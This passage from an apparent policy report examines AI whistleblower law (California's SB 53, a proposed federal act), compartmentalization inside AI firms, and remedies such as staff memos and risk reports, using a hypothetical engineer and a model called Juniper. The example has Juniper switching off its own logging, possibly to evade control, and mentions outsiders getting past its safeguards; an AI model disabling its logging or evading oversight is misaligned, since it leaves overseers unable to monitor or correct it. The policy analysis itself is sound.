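| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025 and not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

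SB 53 is the most important of these for now because it is in force where many of the companies are based. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government verify their claims. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, a covered employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

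SB 53 sets a high bar for danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Juniper's tendency to switch off its logging might qualify if the model seemed to be evading control. A drone contract like Google's in 2017 probably wouldn't, however strongly employees objected.

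Lena has another problem under SB 53, because assessing such risks isn't part of her job as an ordinary engineer. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, but she might have no special protection for reporting a danger that isn't illegal. The federal bill would cover her, but if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

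Compartmentalization weakens all four, because people can report only what they have seen. If ten testers know about the logging, only those ten can tell the attorney general, and the law gives nobody else a right to find out. The requirement of a reasonable belief makes this worse. Tom knows that Juniper switches off its logging, and Aisha knows that an outsider got past its safeguards in an afternoon. Each might decide that the fault they know about isn't dangerous enough to report. Together they might have a strong case, but neither will know that if the company's rules stop them from talking to each other.

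These laws also do little for debate among colleagues. SB 53 protects a report to someone who can investigate, but it wouldn't protect Tom if he posted the same facts on Slack to persuade his team.

The risk to legitimate secrets is fairly small. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected crime or other violation. The law doesn't cover reports of conduct that is reckless but legal, or disclosures to a newspaper.

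### What companies tell governments about internal models

Regular reports from companies let a government learn about risks without waiting for a whistleblower. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months by default, though a company can propose another reasonable schedule.

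*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper from January 2026, finds three weaknesses in how American and European rules handle such models. Some rules don't make clear whether they cover a model that the public can't use. Some require an assessment at one point in time, although companies keep changing their internal models. And regulators depend on the companies for information, so they may not know what to ask about. A quarterly summary helps with the last two, but if a company updates a model every few days, the model will change many times between summaries.

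*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes sending the most sensitive details to regulators in confidence. This is sensible security, but it could leave a state official knowing more about a model than most of the developer's own employees.

Companies could inform staff with little extra work by giving them the summary already written for the regulator, minus any security details. The company has already checked what it can safely disclose to outsiders. Sharing the summary with staff would still carry some risk, since a few thousand employees may be more likely to leak it than a state office that must keep it confidential.

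Anthropic has gone further than SB 53 by promising to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behavior or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed. Its employees can read that analysis. But Anthropic decides whether a model is risky enough to require one, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out about the related rule for Risk Reports. An employee can't dispute that decision without knowing that the model exists.

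### What each remedy would do for Lena

These remedies work differently, as the four conditions show. The last column combines how likely a leak is with how much harm it would do.

| Remedy | Would she know a decision is pending? | Would she know the facts? | Could she discuss them? | Could she reach whoever decides? | Added leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A staff memo before the decision | Yes | Most of them | Yes | Yes, if it says where to send comments | A leak is fairly likely but does limited harm |
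| Risk reports like Anthropic's | Not reliably | Most, or all if she is one of the 200 | Probably, with others who have read the same version | Sometimes, through feedback on drafts | Moderate, mostly from the 200 |
| An anonymous reporting line | No | No | No | Yes, for violations | Very low |
| A safety review before each stage | Only if the company announces it | Only if she can read the safety case | Mostly among the reviewers | Only if reviewers take comments | Low |
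| Reviewers with wide clearance | No | Later, if they publish | Only what they publish, unless she is an approved contact | Indirectly | Low if they are few |
| Whistleblower law | No | No | Hardly | Yes, or a government that can intervene | Low |
| Confidential reports to regulators | No | No | No | No | Low |

An anonymous reporting line and a whistleblower law would be nearly useless to her on her own, because she has nothing specific to report, but they would be very useful to the testers. A safety review could be excellent and still leave her uninformed.

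The staff memo comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Lena would have to trust the people who edited it, but a few reviewers who can see both versions would largely fix that. Together, the memo and the reviewers would give her the date, the 40 failures in 1,000 tasks, permission to discuss them, and someone to send her objection to. The training method would stay within the restricted group, which would grow by five people. If the chief executive still released Juniper on schedule, he or she would at least have heard the actual case against it.

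Neither measure works for a classified project, where the company can't decide who reads the memo. Both also take time. A company that gives its staff a week to comment may fall a week behind a rival, and executives who believe they are in a close race will be tempted to skip this step for the decisions that matter most. A board could discourage this by requiring the chief executive to explain in writing, before the release, why staff didn't get the memo.
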